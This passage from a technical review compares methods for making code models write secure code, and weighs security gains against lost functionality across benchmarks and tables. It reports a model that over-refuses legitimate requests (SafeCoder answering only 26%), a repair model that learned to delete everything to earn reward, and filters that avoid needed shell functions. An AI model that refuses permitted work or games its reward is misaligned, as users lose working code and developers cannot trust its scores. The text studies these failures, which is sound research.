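| CyberSecEval, secure | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
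| CWEval in Python, secure and working | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| HumanEval+, Pass@1 | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+, Pass@1 | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| CyberSecEval false refusals, answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |

PurpCode's security rate rose by almost 59 points on CodeLMSec, where CodeQL grades the code without checking whether it works, but its score rose by four points on CWEval, which requires code to be both secure and working. The CWEval gain is probably a single task, because all the scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests the benchmark has 25 tasks. General coding performance hardly changed.

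ProSec does better in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues', where it produced much less working code on security tasks. The two sets of tests used different starting models, and one of ProSec's developers helped Liu and colleagues set it up. Its gain on CWEval is only two programs out of about 25 tasks. Still, the conflicting results make it harder to say that ProSec always damages working code.

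SafeCoder's results show why refusals need to be counted separately. It made the model nearly perfect on CodeLMSec, but the model then answered only 26% of the requests in CyberSecEval's false-refusal test, which has 750 legitimate requests that sound like preparations for an attack. PurpCode answered 98%, and the larger PurpCode-32B answered 93%, close to two commercial models of the time, o4-mini (93%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (96%).

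A model can have a low refusal rate and still avoid necessary functions, because these tests check whether it answers, not whether its program works. In the false-refusal test, a language model classifies each reply as a refusal or not. XSCode, which Liu and colleagues built, contains 589 short, harmless coding requests with words that suggest security problems. An answer passes if the model doesn't refuse and CodeGuru finds no flaw. An administrator's tool that can't run pipes would pass both tests.

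XSCode can reward avoidance by scoring a harmless stub above a working shell program that CodeGuru wrongly flags. The rise from 83.9% to 97.3% could therefore reflect fewer refusals, more secure programs or more incomplete ones. Unit tests on the XSCode answers would help separate these explanations.

### What teams found in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025 judged code models on both safety and usefulness. Five university teams tried to make an eight-billion-parameter model safer, while five others tried to get harmful answers or vulnerable code out of it. Amazon also tested the models on legitimate requests, some worded like attacks, so a team could not win by refusing everything.

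In *SECURELION*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to build a system that includes a separate model for repairing code. The repair model cut the frequency of vulnerable code by 76% but reduced performance on programming tasks with unit tests by 3.9%. According to Liu and colleagues' report for the challenge, Amazon's model tuned with PurpCode also dropped on tasks with unit tests, from 57.6% to 54.1%, while it went from 92.7% to 93.0% on tasks without them. Naik and colleagues likewise thought that changes to the code were most likely to hurt results on tasks with unit tests.

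Naik and colleagues tried several rewards after their repair model learned to delete everything. They first scaled the reward by how closely a repair matched a reference solution. This stopped the deletion, but many correct repairs look different from the reference, and learning stalled. They then had a language model rate how thorough each repair was and how well it preserved function. The next table shows the average response length and the share of repairs that passed CodeGuru on programs from the competition.

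| Reward and training data | Repairs that pass CodeGuru | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer and similarity to a reference repair | 58.5% | 522 |
| Analyzer and language-model rating | 82.0% | 1,122 |
| The same, with a limit on reasoning length | 88.0% | 948 |
| The same, with harder training examples | 95.3% | 1,046 |
| The same, with a limit on code length | 86.8% | 754 |
| The same, trained for 1,800 steps instead of 1,000 | 96.3% | 739 |

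Rewarding thoroughness doubled the length of the responses, and some of the models ran out of tokens before finishing a repair. The team fixed this with length penalties and more training. Their final repair model showed no loss on the tested programming tasks, while the version trained only by fine-tuning lost 1.2 points. About 3,000 of the training examples were secure programs that the model should leave unchanged, which may have helped.

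Avoidance of shell functions is clearest in some of the competition's simplest safeguards. Naik and colleagues trained a filter to block malicious requests. It also blocked requests that explicitly asked for Python's `os` library in ways that led to command injection, though its training instructions contained no rules about vulnerabilities. They left it out of the final rounds because they no longer needed the time it saved. A separate filter replaced patterns such as `os.system` in finished code with preset alternatives. Such a rule avoids the function by design if it ignores where the command comes from.

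A filter that wrongly blocks a safe call can harm security as well as usefulness. Liu and colleagues warn against such imprecise filters, giving the example of a model that correctly calls `subprocess.Popen` without a shell and has its answer rejected anyway. In some such conversations, the false alarm made the model's later answers less secure.

### Unit tests and attacks as rewards

Unit tests can also be part of the reward. Naik and colleagues' first reward for the model that answers users did not run its code, and its score on tested programming tasks fell by 10%. They then added 848 ordinary tasks with this reward:

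| Result on the unit tests | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves a task that the earlier model failed | 1.5 |
| Solves a task that the earlier model also solved | 1 |
| Fails a task that the earlier model also failed | 0 |
| Fails a task that the earlier model solved | −1 |

The last row directly penalises the loss of a working program. The team included these tasks in a training set of about 17,000 conversations and measured almost no loss of utility. Training took about 29 hours on one cloud server, partly because it had to wait for external tools. But as in PurpCode, the tests covered ordinary tasks that a model could pass without using a shell.

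*SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines both checks on the same program:

R = α·R_func + β·R_sec

The reward is a weighted sum of R_func, which comes from unit tests, and R_sec, which comes from Bandit's findings, with weights α and β. Because the two parts are added, an empty program that satisfies Bandit still gets a reward of β. A working program can lose part of R_sec if Bandit flags it, and Bandit flags even safe shell calls. If α is too small, the model gets more reward for avoiding flagged calls than for using them to solve the task. In a small pilot, of the versions tested, only the one with this combined reward solved any tasks with programs that Bandit did not flag.

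*SecureCodeRL* also gives partial credit, such as for a program that runs but prints nothing. This can help early in training, when most programs may fail their tests and a pass-or-fail reward would give the model little to learn from. But as with the SAFE@1 score, an administrator's tool that fails on every pipe would earn partial credit, so the tests for pipes would need most of the weight.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards individual tokens that belong to secure patterns and penalises every token in a program that has a vulnerability. This could teach a model to add `shlex.quote`. But neither the reward nor the penalty depends on whether the program works, and the penalty also applies to a `popen` call that only needed its input quoted.

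A reward that multiplies the two checks would close the gap in the additive formula:

R = (1 if all unit tests pass, otherwise 0) × (1 if every attack fails, otherwise 0)

If a task needs a shell, the reward is 0 for a stub, a refusal or a tool that can't run pipes. A working tool gets 1 as long as outsiders can't exploit it, even if an analyzer flags its shell call. Attacks on the tool would test its security in place of the analyzer, as they do for most tasks in CWEval.

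The main difficulty is the work of writing the tasks. CWEval has only 119 hand-written tasks, while SecCoderX has 24,000 prompts and no tests. SecCoderX scores ten programs per prompt in each of five passes through the data, which comes to as many as 1.2 million programs for each model it trains. Running that many programs in isolation and attacking them would take much more computing time than comparing their length and structure.

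Developers could instead use proxies for most prompts and reserve full tests for functions they want the model to keep using. Naik and colleagues' 848 tested tasks made up about 5% of their training set. A few hundred tasks that need a shell, mixed with others where a shell is dangerous, might be enough to keep the model using `popen` when needed, though none of these teams tried this.

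## Do prompts, decoding rules and model editing avoid the cost?

Developers can get secure code without the expense of writing and running thousands of tested tasks. They can add an instruction to the prompt, restrict which tokens the model may pick, or make a small direct change to its weights. Several of these methods only slightly reduce how often the code works on average, but that average doesn't show whether the model can still use `popen` where a task needs it.

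### Asking for secure code

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code. Wang and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench's general programming problems, and correctness fell by 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3, two OpenAI reasoning models from April 2025. They use the drop to argue for training models to write secure code without a reminder. But their own training method, SecPI, lowered correctness on the same benchmark by up to 6.8%, depending on the model, so training doesn't always preserve correctness better than a reminder does.

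A reminder can also fail to fix the flaw. In one of their examples, QwQ had to write a function that greets a user by name on a web page. It inserted the name unchanged, which lets a user plant a script in the page. When asked for secure code, it tried to make the function safer but did not identify this risk. It removed the spaces around the name, which does not stop the attack.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for reminders. The researchers tested six open-weight models on CWEval's 119 tasks and had each model write ten programs per task. The table shows the average share of tasks for which at least one of the ten programs met the condition. BRACE is their method, and RESCUE and CodeGuarder are older methods that look up security examples and add them to the prompt.

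| Prompt | Works | Secure | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81.1% | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| With a security reminder | 80.8% | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| With CodeGuarder | 76.6% | 64.7% | 58.1% |
| With RESCUE | 78.4% | 70.5% | 64.7% |
| With BRACE | 78.9% | 75.8% | 69.6% |

The reminder raised the joint score by 12 points with almost no loss of function. This doesn't contradict the LiveCodeBench result, because scoring over ten attempts can hide a loss. If a reminder lowered the chance that a single program works from 50% to 40%, the chance that at least one of ten works would only drop from 99.9% to 99.4%. Most users ask once, so they would experience the larger drop.

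Larger tasks leave more room for a loss of correctness. BaxBench has 392 tasks that ask for the complete server side of a web application, and it tests each program by running and attacking it. Wang and colleagues cite its developers' 2025 results, among others, as evidence that security prompts significantly reduce correctness. They also tested SecPI on BaxBench with QwQ, which they first trained on the benchmark's format because too few of its programs worked. With SecPI, QwQ's Secure-Pass@1 rose from about 18% to 22%.

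### BRACE: naming the likely weakness

BRACE replaces the general reminder with a warning about particular weaknesses. A language model reads the task and lists the CWE types that a programmer might introduce while solving it. BRACE discards any that don't exist in the CWE catalogue, looks up the official description and advice for the rest, and appends both to the task. The code model then has to keep the requested behaviour, apply the advice and avoid the listed weaknesses. The method requires no training and works with any model that accepts text.

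On HumanEval, four open-weight models averaged 79.9% with BRACE and 79.7% without it. Some models changed more than the average, with Qwen3-8B gaining 5.5 points and the small Gemma3-4B losing 4.9. HumanEval problems rarely call for a risky function, so a model could keep its score while never using `popen`. On CWEval, where risky functions matter more, the share of tasks with a working program fell by 2.2 points, or two to three tasks per model.

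The largest security gains were on CyberNative, a collection of coding requests that tend to produce flaws. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues used it to test six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 21.8% of the programs were safe with no security instruction, 84.3% with a reminder and 95.4% with BRACE. Refusals counted as unsafe, so the models can't have scored well by refusing, but the figures don't show whether the programs worked.

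They also depend on a judge, a small language model fine-tuned to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Its output matched the labels for 95.5% of 800 programs from the dataset, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL. A judge trained this way might learn to associate certain function names with unsafe answers, and would then give a high score to a model that avoids those names.

Some CyberNative requests explicitly require an unsafe function, and Xu and colleagues count replacing it as a success. In their example, a C++ program has to store "This is a long string" in an array of 20 characters, copy it with `strcpy` into an array of 10, and print the copy. With BRACE, the model shortened the text, used the length-limited `strncpy` and printed only the first nine characters. They say this preserves the behaviour the task requires.

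The text doesn't fit in either array, so no program could have followed all the instructions. Replacing `strcpy` is a reasonable way to keep the program safe. But a model that never writes `strcpy` does as well here as one that compares the sizes. Telling the two apart would require a request whose second array is large enough for the text.

BRACE's instructions could conflict for the administrator's tool. The list would probably include command injection, which MITRE advises fixing by replacing shell calls with functions that take separate arguments. A model can't follow that advice and keep pipes working. In a test on four open-weight models, giving only the weaknesses' numbers and names, without the advice, made 88.0% of programs safe, compared with 91.2% for the full text and 44.2% for names picked at random. The short version would therefore keep most of the security gain and leave the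 model freer to choose a fix that preserves the shell.

### Banned names and rules about input

A team can also put standing instructions in a file that its coding assistant reads with every request. Two instructions meant to prevent command injection can have very different effects:

| Code | "Never use `os.popen` or `shell=True`" | "Never let an outsider's text reach a shell unquoted" |
|---|---|---|
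| `os.popen("uname -r")` | forbidden | allowed |
| `os.popen(pipeline)`, from a trusted operator | forbidden | allowed |
| `os.popen("wc -l -- " + shlex.quote(filename))`, from a visitor | forbidden | allowed |
| `os.popen("wc -l " + filename)`, from a visitor | forbidden | forbidden |
| `subprocess.run(["/bin/sh", "-c", command])`, from a visitor | allowed | forbidden |

The ban is in effect a policy of function avoidance, which forbids three harmless programs and permits the most dangerous one. A team that never needs a shell may still prefer the ban, because a simple text search can check most of it. The rule about input matches the actual danger, but applying it requires knowing where the text comes from, which may be decided in another file or not stated at all.

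A decoding rule can enforce a ban more strictly than an instruction can. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero, scales up the others until they add up to 100% again, and picks from those. Here is an invented example for the token after `os.`:

| Next token | Before the ban | After banning `popen` |
|---|---|---|
| `popen` | 60% | 0% |
| `system` | 25% | 62.5% |
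| `path` | 10% | 25% |
| Anything else | 5% | 12.5% |

Banning `popen` more than doubles the chance that the model generates `os.system`, which also starts a shell. If that were banned too, the model would mostly generate `path`, which doesn't run commands, so the program would probably fail.

A decoder can't easily enforce the rule about input when the model chooses `popen`, because the model hasn't yet written the argument, which could be a fixed string or a visitor's file name. The decoder could wait and require `shlex.quote` around any variable that follows. That would fix the line counter but break the administrator's tool, because the shell would treat the operator's quoted pipeline as the name of a single program.

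The CodeGuard+ decoding method prunes continuations that would violate a security constraint, so the amount of functionality it preserves depends on those constraints. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it sometimes led the model to drop the risky step or leave a function empty.

### CoSec and CoGATE: a second model helps choose

CoSec doesn't need a list of forbidden words. It runs a small model trained on secure code, called the expert, alongside the main model. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, describe how the improved version, CoSec+, picks each token:

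1. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. The expert proposes a token x, picked at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The decoder accepts x if a < min(1, B(x) / S(x)), where B(x) is the main model's probability for x, S(x) is the expert's, and a is normally 0.3.
4. If the decoder rejects x, the main model picks the token.

Suppose the next token is either `os`, which leads to `os.popen`, or `subprocess`. The main model gives `os` 60% and `subprocess` 40%, while the expert gives them 10% and 90%. If the expert proposes `subprocess`, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and the decoder accepts the token. The decoder also accepts `os` when the expert proposes it. The program therefore uses `os` only 10% of the time, as the expert would.

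If the main model gives `os` 80%, the ratio for `subprocess` drops to 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and the decoder rejects it. The decoder then samples from the main model, and `os` appears 82% of the time overall. A small change in the main model's probabilities therefore determines whether the function is kept. This can protect `popen` in the administrator's tool if the main model gives it a high probability, but it protects an exploitable call in the same way.

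Hu and colleagues point out a flaw in the acceptance rule. The lower the probability the expert assigns to the token it proposes, the larger the ratio and the more easily the decoder accepts that token. An expert that is highly uncertain about the next token might spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, giving each 0.002%. The decoder would then accept any proposed token to which the main model gives more than 0.0006%, so nearly random tokens could end up in the program.

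Their method, CoGATE, adds a check before step 2. The expert may propose a token only if it is confident enough, measured either by its highest probability or by how concentrated its probabilities are overall. Otherwise the main model chooses alone. For StarCoder-7B, requiring a highest probability of about 50% to 70% worked best. Lower thresholds let in harmful proposals, and above 90% the expert rarely proposed a token.

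The table shows results for four of the six models, with CoGATE judging confidence by overall concentration:

| Model | HumanEval Pass@1, untouched → CoSec+ → CoGATE | CWEval Secure-Pass@1, untouched → CoSec+ → CoGATE |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6.1B | 17.0% → 14.0% → 17.7% | 10.5% → 11.2% → 12.6% |
| StarCoder-7B | 19.5% → 16.5% → 15.2% | 10.9% → 12.7% → 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.2% → 22.0% → 23.4% | 9.2% → 11.0% → 12.4% |
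| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% → 68.2% → 70.9% | 13.6% → 16.4% → 19.8% |

CoGATE raised the joint score for all four models by 2 to 6 points, and three of them kept their general coding ability. The fourth, StarCoder-7B, lost more than a fifth of its Pass@1 on HumanEval, although its Pass@10 rose from 48.0% to 54.5%.

The check helps when the expert is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. If the worse program in each of its training pairs is always the one that uses `os.popen`, the expert may well be confident that `subprocess` comes next, regardless of who supplies the command. In the example above, the expert gives `subprocess` 90%, so it would pass the check and steer the administrator's tool away from `os.popen`. Switching to `subprocess` does no harm by itself if the program then uses `shell=True`, but the same expert would probably steer it away from that too.

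### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to change how the model continues text in particular contexts. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 710 such edits from pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, including cases of command injection. Each edit makes the model more likely to write the first 50 tokens of the repair when given up to 150 tokens of the code before the flaw.

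They compared several ways of making the edits. DINM looks for the neurons most involved in a continuation and adjusts those. UltraEdit calculates the change directly, without repeated training steps, and applies it in the second-to-last layer. The team's own method, SafeEdit, starts from a model edited with UltraEdit and trains it further on ordinary code, with a penalty for moving the edited weights:

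SafeEdit loss = ordinary training loss + μ × (distance of the edited weights from their values after editing)²

With μ = 0.001, training can restore the model's general coding ability without simply undoing the security edits. The first figure in each table cell is the share of valid programs in which CodeQL found no flaw, and the second is Pass@1 on HumanEval. The models picked tokens with little randomness.

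| Method | LLaMA3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 68.6% / 38.1% | 77.8% / 46.7% | 76.4% / 82.7% |
| DINM | 81.2% / 24.0% | 82.0% / 44.3% | 83.2% / 76.2% |
| UltraEdit | 71.9% / 38.9% | 81.0% / 31.1% | 82.9% / 83.0% |
| SafeEdit | 70.6% / 45.7% | 72.2% / 59.1% | 85.3% / 74.1% |

Editing LLaMA with DINM made its code more secure but reduced the number of problems it could solve by over a third. UltraEdit caused no such loss in LLaMA, but it reduced the number DeepSeek-Coder solved by a third. The damage also grows with the number of edits. LLaMA3.2-3B solved 26.7% of the problems before editing, 23.1% after 50 edits with DINM and 12.8% after all 710. Each edit is small, but the side effects add up because the model uses the same weights for every request.

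SafeEdit raised Pass@1 well above the original level for two of the three models. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training on ordinary code. Qwen, the strongest model, lost nearly 9 points, much as the larger Qwen model did when Wu and colleagues tuned it with SafeCoder. DeepSeek-Coder's security fell below its original level.

On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, SafeEdit improved Secure-Pass@1 for all eight models tested. The average rose from 44.3% to 50.3%. CoSec lowered it to 36.6%.

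The security figures in the table above rely on CodeQL alone, which missed most of the vulnerable programs in Dai and colleagues' sample. Sun and colleagues checked 40 programs by hand and agreed with CodeQL on 37. CodeQL may have done better there because they used a corrected set of queries and ran only those for the weakness each task was designed to provoke.

### Task vectors and their strength setting

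A task vector is a model's weights after some training minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the original weights reproduces the trained model, and subtracting it pushes the model away from what it learned. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines two such vectors in a method called SecVecCoder.

They tune one copy of the model to prefer secure programs and another to prefer vulnerable ones, using LPO's masked loss on the 803 pairs from SVEN. With W for the weights and τ for the two vectors, the final model is

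W_final = W_original + τ_secure − θ·τ_vulnerable

The number θ sets how strongly the model moves away from the vulnerable copy. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.46 in the vulnerable one. The two vectors' entries for this weight are +0.03 and −0.04. With θ = 1.5, the final value is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.59, which is further from the original than the value in either trained copy.

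This works better if the two vectors point in different directions. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, about 96% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's changed weights moved in the same direction in both copies, probably because both had mainly learned the style of the training code. With LPO, only about 17% did. Subtracting the LPO vector therefore removes less of what the two copies share.

The team tried several strengths and chose 1.5, which gave the best average. They noticed a loss of function in programs that models wrote at high strengths. The table compares SecVecCoder with earlier methods on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, using averages over six models calculated from each model's published scores.

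| Method | Pass@1 | Secure-Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.4% | 61.6% |
| CoSec | 81.0% | 61.9% |
| SVEN | 80.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepGuard | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder | 82.0% | 72.4% |
| SecVecCoder | 88.6% | 78.9% |

SecVecCoder is the only method here that raised both scores on average. The gain ranges from 2 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 36 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each of the 17 tasks is worth about 6 points of a model's score. The team also chose θ by comparing results on these tasks, which favours their method.

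A second set of 12 tasks is a fairer check because its weakness types don't appear in the training pairs. On this set, the average Secure-Pass@1 rose from 52% to 71%, and all six models improved. SafeCoder scored slightly higher, at 74%, but its training data covers some of those weaknesses.

In these tests, run by a competing team, DeepGuard had more mixed results. It guides decoding with signals from several of the model's layers. On the 17 tasks, it raised the average joint score by 8 points but lowered the share of working programs by 8 points. The tradeoff was clearest with StarCoder2-3B, where the share of working programs fell from 89% to 60%. Nearly all the programs that still worked were secure, but the joint score fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.5%. On the 12 other tasks, DeepGuard lowered the average joint score from 52% to 43%.

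Either function avoidance or general damage that happened to hit the vulnerable programs hardest could produce a pattern like StarCoder2-3B's. SecVecCoder's subtraction could also cause function avoidance. If the vulnerable programs in the training pairs call `os.popen` and the secure ones don't, part of τ_vulnerable is a tendency to write `os.popen`. Subtracting one and a half times τ_vulnerable would then make the model less likely to write `os.popen`, even for trusted commands.

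### Access, cost and reversibility

The methods differ in what a developer needs in order to use them and in how easily they can be undone:

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra cost per request | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reminder | text only | none | slightly longer prompt | delete it |
| BRACE | text only | none | one more model call, reusable for the same task, and a longer prompt | leave out the warning |
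| Token constraints | next-token probabilities | writing the constraints | checks during decoding | switch them off |
| CoSec | next-token probabilities and an expert with the same vocabulary | 10 to 100 minutes of training | 1.4 to 3.2 times the waiting time | switch off the expert |
| UltraEdit | weights | one to two minutes | almost none | restore the old weights |
| SafeEdit | weights | about seven hours for LLaMA3.1-8B | almost none | restore the old weights |
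| SecVecCoder | weights | 0.7 to 1.8 hours on one graphics processor | almost none | remove the two vectors |

CoGATE needs about as much computation as CoSec, because it only adds a simple calculation on probabilities the expert has already produced. People who use a commercial model through a text interface can use only the options in the first two rows.

None of the published scores for these methods separately measures tasks that need a shell. In the SecVecCoder comparison, the command-injection tasks are listing a directory and looking up a user, and both can be done with a list of arguments instead of a shell. The BRACE and CoGATE results on CWEval are averages over many kinds of weakness. A method could make a model fail at every program like the administrator's tool without visibly changing any of these scores.

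If that happened, a prompt or a decoding rule would be the easiest to correct, because the underlying model could still write the tool and the developer could lift the restriction for that one request. If the weights had been edited, the developer would have to keep a second copy of the model or, with SecVecCoder, remove the vectors.
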